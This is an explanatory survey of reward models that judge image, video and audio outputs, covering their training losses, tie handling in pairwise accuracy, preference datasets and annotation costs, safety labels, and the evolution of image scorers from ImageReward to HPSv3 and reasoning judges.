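# Reward models for image, video and audio preferences

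## What a reward model does with text, pictures and sound

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system roughly as human raters would. Developers build them because training a generator takes many more judgements than people can give. The reward model learns from thousands of human comparisons, or hundreds of thousands in the larger datasets, and can then score as many new outputs as a training run produces. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became standard for chatbots, and researchers have since applied it to systems that describe photographs, answer questions about video, draw pictures and speak. Researchers call the system being trained the "policy", and also call the reward model a "judge".

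A reward model for pictures or sound usually starts as a multimodal language model, which accepts images, video or audio alongside text. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training such reward models. It writes the reward model as a function r(x, y), where x is the input and y is the response, and either may contain something other than text.

### Preference pairs

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs because most people can say which of two pictures they like better, but few can rate a picture out of 10 and mean the same thing by that score a week later. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks the better one or a tie.

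"Better" still depends on what the rater is looking for. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, attach a written criterion to each pair for this reason. In one of their text-to-image pairs the criterion is whether an owl-headed character has a symmetrical face, and a rater who cared about the lighting might well pick the other portrait. Three doctoral students did the annotation. The team discarded 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed, which left 3,725 pairs in the benchmark they call Omni-RewardBench. Filtering of this sort is sensible, but it means that a judge's accuracy on the benchmark is its accuracy on questions people could agree about. (Pairs involving audio are much scarcer than pairs of texts or images.)

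### Discriminative judges: one number per response

A discriminative reward model outputs a single number for each response. The labels contain no numbers, though, only winners and losers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If the judge gives the chosen response a score s⁺ and the rejected one a score s⁻, the model sets the probability that a person prefers the chosen response at

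P = σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the training loss is −ln P, averaged over all the pairs.

Suppose the judge scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotators had picked the other response, the same scores would have given a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Training adjusts the judge's weights to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The adjustments get smaller as the gap grows, and at a gap of 3 the loss is only 0.05.

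The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so shifting both by the same amount, to 101.2 and 100.4 for example, would not change the result. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that this shift can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. This doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt, but it can mislead someone who filters a dataset by keeping every output that scores above a fixed cutoff.

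The score comes from a small added layer, the value head, which turns the language model's internal state into a single number. Jin and colleagues started from MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open omni-modal model (one that takes in text, images or video, and audio directly). They froze its vision and audio encoders and trained the language model and the head. Li and colleagues froze the whole of a small vision-language model and trained only a head of 2,048 parameters. They used no human preference labels. Each training pair ranked a caption from the web above a copy with one fact changed, such as a red fence made blue. They trained two heads with the same architecture on different halves of these edits. The heads tied on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucination, a gap that came from the choice of pairs.

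### Generative judges: a written verdict

A generative reward model receives the prompt and usually both responses, writes an assessment, and ends by naming the better response. The simplest way to train it is to raise the probability of the correct final token, "A" or "B". More recent work uses reinforcement learning on the verdict. In the scheme Wang and colleagues describe, the model writes its reasoning and then its answer. It gets 1 point if the answer matches the human label and 1 point if the output follows the required format. The quality of the reasoning isn't scored, so a correct answer in the right format gets both points even if the reasoning is bad.

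The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) credits to Shao and colleagues in 2024. It samples a group of judgements on the same pair, subtracts the group's mean reward from each judgement's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the above-average judgements more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If four of six judgements are right, each right one gets about +0.7 and each wrong one about −1.4. If all six are right or all six are wrong, the judge learns nothing from the pair.

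The division into two kinds is slightly too simple. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) also classifies judges by whether they score each response alone (pointwise) or compare candidates (pairwise). *VideoRewardBench* (2025) adds a "semi-scalar" class for judges that fit neither kind.

### Pairwise accuracy, and what ties do to it

Researchers mostly grade judges by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs that the judge orders as the human label does. With ties excluded, guessing gives 50%, so a score of 60% is only 10 points above chance. Small test sets also make scores noisy. A judge that guesses on 400 pairs will score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time.

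Many evaluations leave out tied pairs, which is convenient but can reverse a ranking. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) give a small example in *Ties Matter*, a paper about automatic metrics for machine translation. Human raters score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. Metric m₁ gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, swapping only the last two. Metric m₂ gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, with different scores for the four translations that the raters scored equally. Six of the fifteen possible pairs are ties. Without them, m₂ orders all nine remaining pairs correctly and m₁ orders eight correctly. When all fifteen pairs are counted, with credit for correctly predicted ties, m₁ scores 93% and m₂ 60%.

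A discriminative judge almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so it needs a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie. Deutsch and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the best result, and Jin and colleagues do the same for the discriminative judges on their benchmark. Generative judges have no threshold to tune and must write "tie" themselves, which biases the comparison somewhat against them.

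Allowing ties adds a third option, so a random pick is right a third of the time, and scores drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the general-purpose models in Jin and colleagues' tests, fell from 76.66% without ties to 66.54% with them. On generated sounds, MiniCPM-o-2.6 fell from 54.80% to 21.90% before any reward training. This is worse than random, probably because the model declared ties where the annotators had preferred one sound.

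It is hard to tell from pairwise accuracy which kind of judge is better. On MMRB2, a four-task benchmark, Li and colleagues' frozen backbone scored 64.6% when prompted as a generative judge, compared with 59.9% for the trained head. But the head needs only one pass through the network per response, while the generative judge has to run in both orders because its verdict can depend on which response comes first. Written reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Jin and colleagues found that it made weaker models more accurate but did little for stronger ones or slightly hurt them, though the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Comparing two responses side by side made a much larger difference, with six generative models doing 18 to 29 points better than when they scored each response alone.

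### Three uses of the score

Reward models were first used in reinforcement learning, where the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. GRPO uses these scores as rewards and subtracts the group's mean, so the arbitrary shift in Bradley-Terry scores has no effect. *GSRM* (2026), a generative speech reward model from Meta trained on 31,000 expert ratings, was used in reinforcement learning to make a speech model sound more natural.

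Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without using a judge during training. It raises the policy's likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the policy as the reference. The judge sorts the policy's own outputs into pairs beforehand, so nobody has to annotate them. Poor sorting can make the model worse. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model gained an average of 1.55 points over three benchmarks after DPO on pairs filtered by written rubrics, but lost 5.32 points after DPO on pairs filtered by outcomes.

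In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested this with sixteen human-ranked stories per prompt. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, its judge picked the worse story in fewer than 30% of cases.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges with higher pairwise accuracy are also better at picking the best of several candidates. Li and colleagues cite a correlation above 0.9 between the accuracy of generative judges on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of image questions, and their best-of-N results on one reasoning test. But in their own experiments with sixteen candidates, a judge's benchmark rank did not predict its usefulness. One possible reason is that sixteen samples from one policy tend to share the same faults, whereas benchmark pairs often come from different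 models and differ more obviously.

### Judging an answer about a sound, and judging the sound

Multimodal judges evaluate responses in two kinds of task. In an understanding task, the prompt contains an image, video or sound, and the response is text. In a generation task, the response is an image, video or sound. The image examples below come from Wang and colleagues, and the others come from Jin and colleagues.

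| | Understanding task | Generation task |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A photograph and a question about a kayaker's clothing; the response is "Yellow" | A request for an image of a cat; the response is the picture |
| Video | A gardening video and a request to describe it from start to finish; the response is a paragraph | A request for a cute dog playing with a ball; the response is a short clip |
| Audio | A recording of about ten seconds and a question about the time of day; the response is a sentence or two | A written description of a sound; the response is an audio clip |

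The audio question shows that an understanding task may need little listening. One answer gives early morning or late evening, on the grounds that trains commonly arrive and depart then. The other gives no specific hour but lists possibilities, with the sounds that would point to each, such as birdsong. To rank them, a judge must recognise what is in the recording, then read and compare the answers. Hiss or a clipped opening doesn't affect the ranking, and a good written description of the clip might be enough to replace the audio.

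Two synthetic recordings of the same sentence can both fit a description such as "a woman reads calmly" and still differ in one metallic vowel, or in a pause where no speaker would pause. *REAL* (2026), a framework for judging generated speech, uses training data that link the overall preference to particular stretches of the audio and to what a listener notices there. A model can be good at recognising sounds and answering questions about them without having learned how such details affect a listener's preference.

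Test results fit that account. In Jin and colleagues' benchmark, with ties excluded, six general-purpose models that accept audio averaged 66% accuracy on answers about sounds and 53% on generated sounds, barely better than guessing. Some of the difference may arise because every generated sound came from a single model, Tango, and two clips from one generator can be hard for anyone to tell apart.

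### From file to score

A reward model works on vectors computed from a file, not on the file itself, so it cannot recover information lost in computing them. *OmniSIFT* (2026) describes the typical omni-modal design, in which each modality has an encoder, a projector converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model uses, and the language model processes those vectors. A reward model adds a last step, which is either a value head or a written verdict.

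For pictures, the encoder in *OmniGround* (2026) cuts each frame into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, pairs consecutive frames and merges each two-by-two block of patches. Each vector that reaches the language model therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels over two frames. For sound, *OmniVinci* (2025) resamples the recording to 16,000 samples a second and computes a mel-spectrogram, a grid of the energy in each frequency band at each moment. Thirty seconds of audio produce 3,000 columns, which the encoder condenses into 750 vectors, one for every 40 milliseconds.

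Video often loses the most information before any encoder runs, when software samples the frames. TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to Google's developer documentation, lists one frame per second as the default for Gemini models, alongside a newer mode in which the model chooses which frames and audio to load. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames, and at the default rate the judge receives about five. That is usually enough to answer a question about a gardening video, but a defect in a generated clip, such as a sixth finger that appears for a third of a second, can fall between two samples.

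Compressing audio also removes information. A recording with 16,000 samples per second cannot hold frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so it loses the highest frequencies of a cymbal crash or a sharp "s". According to *Audio understanding*, Google's Gemini guide for developers, the system reduces audio to 16 Kbps, merges all channels into one and uses 32 tokens per second. A judge built on it therefore cannot use the stereo placement of instruments. The encoder's training also affects which details it keeps. *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder trained on speech recognition, where the goal is to get the words right. That task does not require the encoder to preserve breath or room echo, although some of it may survive.

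Converting the input to text discards the most information. When a judge cannot take in a modality, developers can have another model describe the input in text, which is called modality bridging. Wang and colleagues deliberately do something similar in an intermediate stage of training. They replace images and videos with captions to carry over what the judge learned from plentiful text data, then bring the originals back. A caption may well be enough to answer a question about a kayaker's clothing. But two synthetic readings of the same sentence have the same transcript, so a judge that receives only the transcript can do no better than call a tie or guess.

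## Preference data and why text and images came first

Developers train reward models on whatever preference pairs they can get, and most available pairs compare texts or involve images. Omni-RewardData, the training set Jin and colleagues assembled in 2025 to go with their benchmark, reflects this imbalance, even though they wanted to train reward models for every modality.

| Task | Largest source | Pairs | Share |
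|---|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | RLAIF-V | 161,302 | 50.8% |
| Text | Skywork-Reward-Preference | 74,277 | 23.4% |
| Image generation | HPDv2 | 70,008 | 22.1% |
| Video generation | VideoDPO | 11,795 | 3.7% |
| Video understanding | none | 0 | 0% |
| Audio, either kind of task | none | 0 | 0% |
| Total | | 317,382 | 100% |

Most of these pairs come from datasets that other groups had already published. For about 69,500 of them, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write a criterion favouring one of the two responses and the matching label, then used three other models to check the result. They did this only for text and images, so the video pairs have only general preferences.

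The totals also depend on what Jin and colleagues chose to include. They sampled 50,000 pairs from HPDv2, an image collection that contains 798,000 human comparisons according to *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), so images could easily have taken up far more of the table. Audio pairs also existed, although the table lists none. Jin and colleagues took benchmark prompts from Audio-Alpaca, a preference set for generated sounds, but left it out of their training data.

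### Align Anything, an early attempt at every modality

Ji and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, tried to fill the gap in December 2024. Their dataset has 200,000 preferences over eight tasks, including answering questions about images, video and audio, and generating each from a written prompt. They drew the prompts from 24 existing datasets and the responses from 27 models.

Human annotators and commercial models labeled the data together, although the team calls it human preference data. The team used 45 annotators, with help from GPT-4o for text and images and Gemini 1.5 Pro for video and audio. The annotators and models scored each response from 0 to 3 on several criteria and gave a reason for each score. Some criteria applied to every modality, such as whether the response followed the prompt, and others to only one, such as whether movement in a video looked natural. They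 also wrote a critique of each response and suggested improvements.

The coverage is less complete than "all-modality" suggests. The audio came from three models that generate sounds from written descriptions, so text-to-speech is missing. The team trained models on data for five of the eight tasks, leaving out video and sound generation.

Ten annotators also compared 100 pairs per task, which showed how consistently people judged each kind of material. They agreed 73.2% of the time on text, 62.5% on answers about images, 63.2% on generated images, 61.8% on answers about audio and 58.7% on generated audio. Agreement on the two video tasks was 62.1% and 60.8%. Adding written critiques raised agreement on generated audio to 64.3% but barely changed it on text.

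### How much longer listening takes

The usual explanation for the shortage is cost. Wang and colleagues call large-scale multimodal annotation "prohibitively expensive", and *REAL* describes large listening tests as costly and slow. Both claims are plausible, but neither includes a price.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured how long raters took to compare chatbot replies in text and in audio. It used 100 exchanges between people and chatbots, each with two candidate replies. One group of raters read the replies, and another heard a speech synthesiser read them aloud. A comparison took 79 seconds on average in text and 136 seconds in audio, about 1.7 times as long. The study paid $12 an hour, or roughly 26 cents per text comparison and 45 cents per audio comparison. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons with one rater each would cost about $26,000 in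 text and $45,000 in audio, before platform fees and quality checks.

That difference is real but far too small to explain a training set with 74,000 text pairs and no audio. It may overstate how much longer listening takes, since the audio group also had to rate the sound quality of each clip. But listeners can't skim. The study required them to play each reply to the end the first time, and in nearly a quarter of audio trials they went back to the first reply after hearing the second. Both groups got faster with practice, but the readers sped up more.

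The length of the material probably matters more than its modality. The audio questions in Jin and colleagues' benchmark use clips of about ten seconds, while the video questions use videos that average 207 seconds. A rater who watches one of these videos at normal speed spends almost three and a half minutes before reading either answer. Pictures ought to be the quickest to compare, because people can look at two side by side but have to play two recordings one after the other. This is an inference from how people look and listen, not a measurement.

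### Whether listeners disagree more

Audio preferences may also cost more to collect if people disagree about sounds more than about texts, because each reliable label would then need more raters.

Broukhim and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses and not from who happened to rate them. For a single rater it was 0.31 in audio and 0.24 in text. Averaging over k raters raises a single-rater value r to

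R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

so with about nine raters the values became 0.81 and 0.74. The differences between audio and text were not statistically significant. When the words are the same, then, listeners seem to be about as reliable as readers, and both groups are unreliable one at a time.

Align Anything reports agreement of 73.2% on text but only 58.7% on generated audio. If these figures give the chance that two raters agree, and each rater independently picks the better response with probability q, then that chance is q² + (1 − q)². This implies a q of about 0.84 for text and 0.71 for audio. A majority vote of five listeners would be right about 85% of the time, roughly matching one reader. The calculation ignores that real pairs vary in difficulty, but it shows that disagreement could raise the price of audio labels much more than listening time does.

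Even so, disagreement doesn't explain why images came before sound. In the same measurements, agreement on both image tasks was within two points of agreement on answers about audio, and the reported spreads of several points overlap. Agreement also varies widely within text. Broukhim and colleagues cite earlier figures of 73% to 77% for summaries and 63% for judgements of helpful and harmless chat, alongside 60% for music. They warn against comparing such percentages across studies. Researchers collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in bulk despite the 63% agreement.

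### When usable generators and base models appeared

People can only compare generated outputs once there are generators worth comparing, and the dates are consistent with this. *VA-JUDGER* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites image preference work from 2023, including the Pick-a-Pic dataset and the ImageReward model, and video preference work from 2024 and 2025. It also lists systems that generate video and sound together, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, both from 2025. The paper's own preference dataset for such clips, VAPref-10K, followed in 2026.

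Jin and colleagues' benchmark gives a rough idea of the supply. It includes generated images from 27 models, generated videos from up to eight, and generated sounds from one. A team that wants pairs with clear and varied differences has much more to choose from in images.

Speech is the exception. The 2022 dataset SOMOS, which *AudioJudge* (2025) uses in studying audio models as judges, has samples from 200 text-to-speech systems. Many generators therefore existed years before Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SpeechJudge* that speech synthesis lacked a large human preference dataset.

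A reward model also needs a pretrained model that can process the medium it scores. For images, researchers could start from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The reward model released with HPDv2, for example, is a fine-tuned CLIP. Researchers had fewer pretrained models to choose from for audio. In late 2024, Ji and colleagues noted that no open foundation model handled all modalities. To score how well text, images, video and audio fitted together, they attached ImageBind, an encoder for several modalities, to the text model Llama 3 8B. More recent teams had an easier start. *SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its reward model for spoken dialogue on Qwen2.5-Omni, which already accepts speech.

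The sequence makes sense, but the causal claim is still an inference. Researchers can collect comparisons before a suitable base model exists, though they have less reason to pay for data they can't yet use.

### Speech researchers asked a different question

Speech researchers had been paying listeners for years, but mostly to rate one recording at a time from 1 to 5. They therefore had many human judgements in a form that preference training can't use directly. Researchers still collect such ratings. Minixhofer (2025), in *TTSDS2*, released more than 11,000 opinion ratings of synthetic speech. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), a systematic review, found that only about 30 of roughly 500 screened papers (6%) used preference signals directly.

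Researchers who need preference pairs can make them from ratings. Shi, Ai and Ling (2025) did this in *Universal Preference-Score-based Pairwise Speech Quality Assessment*, citing the scarcity of preference data. But the conversion can exclude close comparisons. For its SOMOS test, *AudioJudge* keeps only pairs whose average ratings differ by more than one point on the five-point scale, because judgements of naturalness are so subjective. That left 593 pairs, all with fairly obvious winners. A judge for a good modern synthesiser mostly has to compare recordings that are closer in quality than these.

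The usual argument for comparing outputs instead of scoring them also applies to sound. Both Huang and colleagues and *UniSRM* (2026), which presents a speech reward model, make this argument.

For speech, this explanation has the most direct support of those considered here, because the ratings exist and the shortage of comparisons is documented. It doesn't explain the shortage for sound effects, where the late arrival of good generators is a more likely cause. Developers can't safely fill the gap in speech comparisons by having a synthesiser read existing text pairs aloud, because readers and listeners in Broukhim and colleagues' study preferred the same reply on only 53 of 100 prompts.

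### What researchers have collected since

The amount of human preference data for speech has grown quickly. Zhang and colleagues collected 99,000 speech pairs with human labels in 2025. *M5-TTS* (2026), which presents a small text-to-speech model, describes an internal judge called VoiceJudge, trained on about 100,000 human-annotated pairs. Its developers plan to release VoiceJudge's weights and inference code, which would let others use it but not retrain it on the same comparisons.

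Other teams avoid paying for a human comparison of every pair. For *UniSRM*, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored both recordings and chose the winner. Lu and colleagues set each label by how the pair was built. In 10,856 of their 13,356 pairs, a real conversation counts as better than a synthetic version of it. In the other 2,500, both sides are synthetic, and a script in spoken style counts as better than one in written style. Labeling pairs this way is cheap and consistent, but it assumes that listeners would always prefer the real conversation or the spoken style.

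Preference datasets for audio understanding are smaller. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) combines 3,028 pairs from two public sources with 4,424 new ones. Four annotators had judged the public pairs, and the team kept only the unanimous ones, well over 80% of the total. People can evidently agree about sound when asked which caption describes it correctly.

Dai, Chen and colleagues collected 51,691 human comparisons of videos for *SAFESORA* (NeurIPS 2024), which they called the first such dataset for text-to-video generation. Tong, Wang and colleagues gathered 42,809 video pairs for *MJ-VIDEO* (2025) and filtered them down to 5,421 for their benchmark, MJ-Bench-Video.

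The table compares these sets with the large text and image collections. Wang and colleagues drew the data for their first stage of training from GRAM-R2, a text set.

| Dataset | What each pair compares | Approximate pairs | How the winner was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM-R2 | Text responses | 1,000,000 | Existing preference labels |
| HPDv2 | Images | 798,000 | Human comparison |
| VoiceJudge training set | Synthetic speech | 100,000 | Human comparison |
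| SpeechJudge-Data | Synthetic speech | 99,000 | Human comparison |
| SafeSora | Generated videos | 51,700 | Human comparison |
| SDiaReward-Dataset | Spoken dialogues | 13,400 | Construction of the pair |
| VAPref-10K | Generated videos with sound | 10,300 | Human comparison |
| Audio caption set | Captions of recordings | 7,500 | Human comparison |
| MJ-Bench-Video | Generated videos | 5,400 | Human comparison |

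By 2026, synthetic speech had more human comparisons than any of the video sets here, though about a tenth as many pairs as the largest text set. If Omni-RewardData were compiled today, its audio column would probably not be empty. Pair counts are only a rough measure of labelling effort. Tong and colleagues' set is the smallest in the table, but they collected 72 annotations for each pair, or about 390,000 in all.

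Machine ratings could also reduce the number of human labels needed. Broukhim and colleagues found that people agreed more with each other on prompts where an AI rater scored the two replies far apart. They estimate that using two human raters instead of three on only those prompts would cut the cost of annotating them by about a third.

### What the labels measure

Most labels on generated video and audio concern how the output looks or sounds and whether it matches the prompt. SpeechJudge has labels for intelligibility and naturalness. VAPref-10K has five criteria: prompt alignment, consistency between picture and sound, audio quality, video quality, and completeness and coherence. Align Anything has labels for how well a response follows instructions and for qualities such as visual appeal and smooth transitions in sound.

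The narrowness is sometimes deliberate. *SpeechCritic* (2026) trains a judge for speech in one language that should match an English reference recording. Its annotators are told to judge only audible characteristics and technical quality, not translation accuracy. Both candidates use the same target text, so this is a sensible way to isolate the voice. But under these instructions, annotators would not mark down a fluent, well-acted mistranslation.

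Labels for honesty, or something close to it, exist mainly for text responses. RLAIF-V, the largest component of Omni-RewardData with 83,124 pairs, is meant to reduce hallucination in answers about images. Annotators for the audio caption set judge correctness as well as naturalness. Honesty is harder to label in generated media. Dai and colleagues start from the common standard that an assistant should be helpful, harmless and honest, but their overall preference labels cover only helpfulness and harmlessness. Their "correctness" criterion is whether objects have natural shapes and obey physical laws, and a convincing fake news clip would meet it.

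### Safety labels for video and audio

SafeSora is the main source of harmlessness preferences for video. Dai and colleagues had annotators label each video, together with its prompt, for 12 kinds of harm, including violence, child abuse, racial discrimination and terrorism. The annotators then chose the safer of two videos and, separately, the more helpful one. The prompt matters because a clip that looks harmless alone can be harmful as a response to a particular request. The team discarded comparisons in which an annotator rated a video tagged as harmful safer than an untagged one.

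Although 48.6% of the prompts could have produced harmful video, only 23.7% of the 57,333 prompt-video combinations received at least one harm tag, most often for sexual content. Weak generators probably explain some of this gap, since Dai and colleagues suggest that the models of the time may have failed to depict the harmful part of some requests. A current generator might well produce more harmful videos, and more realistic ones, from the same prompts.

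MJ-Bench-Video also has labels for safety, and for bias in how videos represent race, gender and age. It overlaps with SafeSora, which supplied 1,496 of its 5,421 pairs. It also seems to contain few clear safety preferences. Tong and colleagues held out 1,085 pairs for testing, but the models' accuracies on safety preferences include 0%, 16.67%, 20%, 25% and 40%. Scores in such large steps suggest that only a handful of test pairs had a safer video to pick, which is too few to establish whether a judge can recognise harm.

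None of the preference sets described here has harmlessness labels for audio. The evaluation set that accompanies Align Anything includes a safety category, with questions about sound combined with images or video that a model may need to refuse. These questions test text responses and don't supply preferences between recordings. Broukhim and colleagues removed offensive or distressing clips before rating began, which is reasonable for a study of reliability but leaves such material unlabelled.

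The omission matters most for voices. *SpeechCritic* asks annotators to favour the candidate that better matches the reference speaker's timbre, pitch range and speaking style. That preference is right for authorised dubbing, but a close match is also what makes an impersonation dangerous, and a judge trained only on these labels would score both equally.

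## How image reward models work

Three reward models from 2023, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, still serve as baselines in papers on judging generated images, although newer models have overtaken them. Before them, researchers mostly compared image generators by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how closely a large set of generated images resembles a set of real photographs, regardless of the prompts. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) had people compare images from nine generators. FID ranked the generators in almost the reverse of the order people did, with a correlation of −0.90, while the paper's own reward model, PickScore, had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking.

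### The scorers of 2023

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts that real users had written. They turned the rankings into 136,892 pairs and trained a model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model combines image and text features from BLIP, a vision-language model, and passes the result through a small network that outputs the score. On held-out pairs, it picked the image the annotators preferred 65.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for plain CLIP. Its accuracy was close to the rate at which two annotators agreed with each other, which was 65.3%.

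Kirstain and colleagues collected their labels from people who were making images for themselves. Their web app showed each user two images generated from the user's prompt. The user picked one or declared a tie, and the app replaced the rejected image with a new one. The training set contains 583,747 of these choices from 4,375 users.

In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) went back to paid annotators for their image collection, HPDv2. They used nine generators and added real photographs because earlier sets contained mostly images from Stable Diffusion and its variants. They also had ChatGPT rewrite many of the prompts, because user-written prompts tend to contain too many style words. About 15% of the prompts in their source database named the same illustrator, Greg Rutkowski.

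PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP and use the same formula:

s(x, y) = T · cos(E_txt(x), E_img(y)).

Here x is the prompt and y is the image. E_txt and E_img are CLIP's text and image encoders, which turn the prompt and image into vectors, and the cosine measures how closely those vectors align. T is a scaling constant. Training applies the Bradley-Terry rule to the scores of the two images being compared, and PickScore's version sets each image's target probability to 50% for a tie.

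Suppose two images have cosines of 0.28 and 0.27 with their prompt. Wu and colleagues report scores with T at 100, so the images score 28 and 27, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is σ(1), or 73%. Differences between generators are small on this scale. On animation prompts, the average HPSv2 score ranged from 23.3 for the weakest generator to 28.2 for the strongest.

### What one similarity score can express

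In plain CLIP, the cosine reflects how well a caption fits a picture. Fine-tuning moves the pictures people preferred closer to their prompts, so the cosine also reflects attractiveness. It can then rank candidates for one prompt. Human raters preferred the image PickScore selected over the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

A single score can't show why one image beat another. An attractive picture of the wrong animal and a dull picture of the right one can get the same score. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than CLIP did, though these sometimes matched the prompt less closely.

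A reward model's predicted preference doesn't show whether people disagree. A prediction of 60% could mean that everyone slightly favours the first image, or that two groups of people have opposite tastes. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, so researchers can check whether users disagree. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most pairs and tests it on 50 held-out choices.

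PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts, a result Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman. However, the experts were their friends and colleagues, who knew the user's idea for the picture only from the prompt. Ties earned half a point, so random guessing scored 56.8%. HPSv2 reached 83.3% on its own test set, above the 78.1% agreement between two people but below the 85.0% agreement between one person and the group's average ranking. A model trained on many people's choices can predict the typical choice better than one person can, which is useful but doesn't show that the model has better judgement.

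### HPSv3 and the larger backbone

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) changed the data, the backbone and the loss. Its dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons and covers newer generators, Midjourney users' own selections and high-quality photographs. The new backbone is Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, which replaces CLIP and has an added value head.

The new loss deals with unreliable labels. The model outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score, and averages over both ranges of scores to predict the preference. If the means differ by 2 and there is no spread, the model predicts an 88% chance that the image with the higher mean is preferred. With a standard deviation of 2 on each score, that falls to about 73%. The model can therefore lower its confidence on a doubtful pair, so a wrong label adds less to the loss.

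The table gives each scorer's accuracy on two of these test sets, from Ma and colleagues, and on the text-to-image part of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a later benchmark by Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025).

| Scorer | Backbone | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | CLIP | 65.1% | 48.6% | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 74.0% | 58.6% | 54.0% |
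| PickScore | CLIP | 79.8% | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 83.3% | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.4% | 76.9% | 60.2% |

Most of HPSv3's gain on HPDv3 seems to come from the backbone. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP under the same conditions, it reached only 63.5% accuracy, slightly below HPSv2. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 66.3% and the 7-billion version 76.3%, though settings chosen for the largest model may not have suited the smaller ones. The new loss added just 0.6 points to the 7-billion version's score on HPDv3, but 2.2 points on PickScore's test set.

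All of the reward models score lower in the last column. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on images from older generators are less accurate on images from newer ones. Their benchmark also leaves out easy pairs, which would lower the scores even if the generators had stayed the same.

### Judges that reason before deciding

General vision-language models do better on those harder pairs with only a prompt that includes a detailed rubric. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% on the same text-to-image test, about 14 points above HPSv3. But *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Flash at 70.8% on the new benchmark and only 65.6% on pairs from HPSv3's domain, where Ma and colleagues report 76.9% for HPSv3. The two samples may differ, but the gap suggests that training a scorer on a particular kind of preference still helps with that kind.

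A judge that writes out its judgement can check the image against each part of the prompt, whereas a CLIP scorer compresses the whole prompt into one vector. *RubricRM* (2026) generates a rubric for each case before judging it, and uses separate models for image generation and image editing.

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) addresses a different concern, that a model attends less to the images as its written reasoning gets longer. Its judge first describes each image. It then lists the claims each response makes, checks them against its descriptions, applies the criteria for the task, and scores each response from 1 to 10. Prompting a Qwen3-VL model to follow these steps, without further training, raised its accuracy on image editing from 62.4% to 66.2% and on visual reasoning from 53.4% to 55.1%.

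Kumar and colleagues also train their judge to reduce position bias. At first, the model chose the first response about twice as often as the second, although the labels were balanced. They then added a reward for picking the same response after the two swap places, which brought the choices close to even. They report that the trained judge scores 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, against 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The difference is within sampling error for 4,000 pairs, and the developers reported the result themselves. It is still notable because the judge uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

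### Judging text answers about images

Researchers use separate benchmarks to test models that judge text answers. VL-RewardBench, one of the two main ones, has three types of task, listed in the reward model survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) as general instructions about images, hallucination detection and reasoning. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built the other, *Multimodal RewardBench*, by collecting answers from various vision-language models and having experts label them. Its 5,211 preference pairs cover general correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering.

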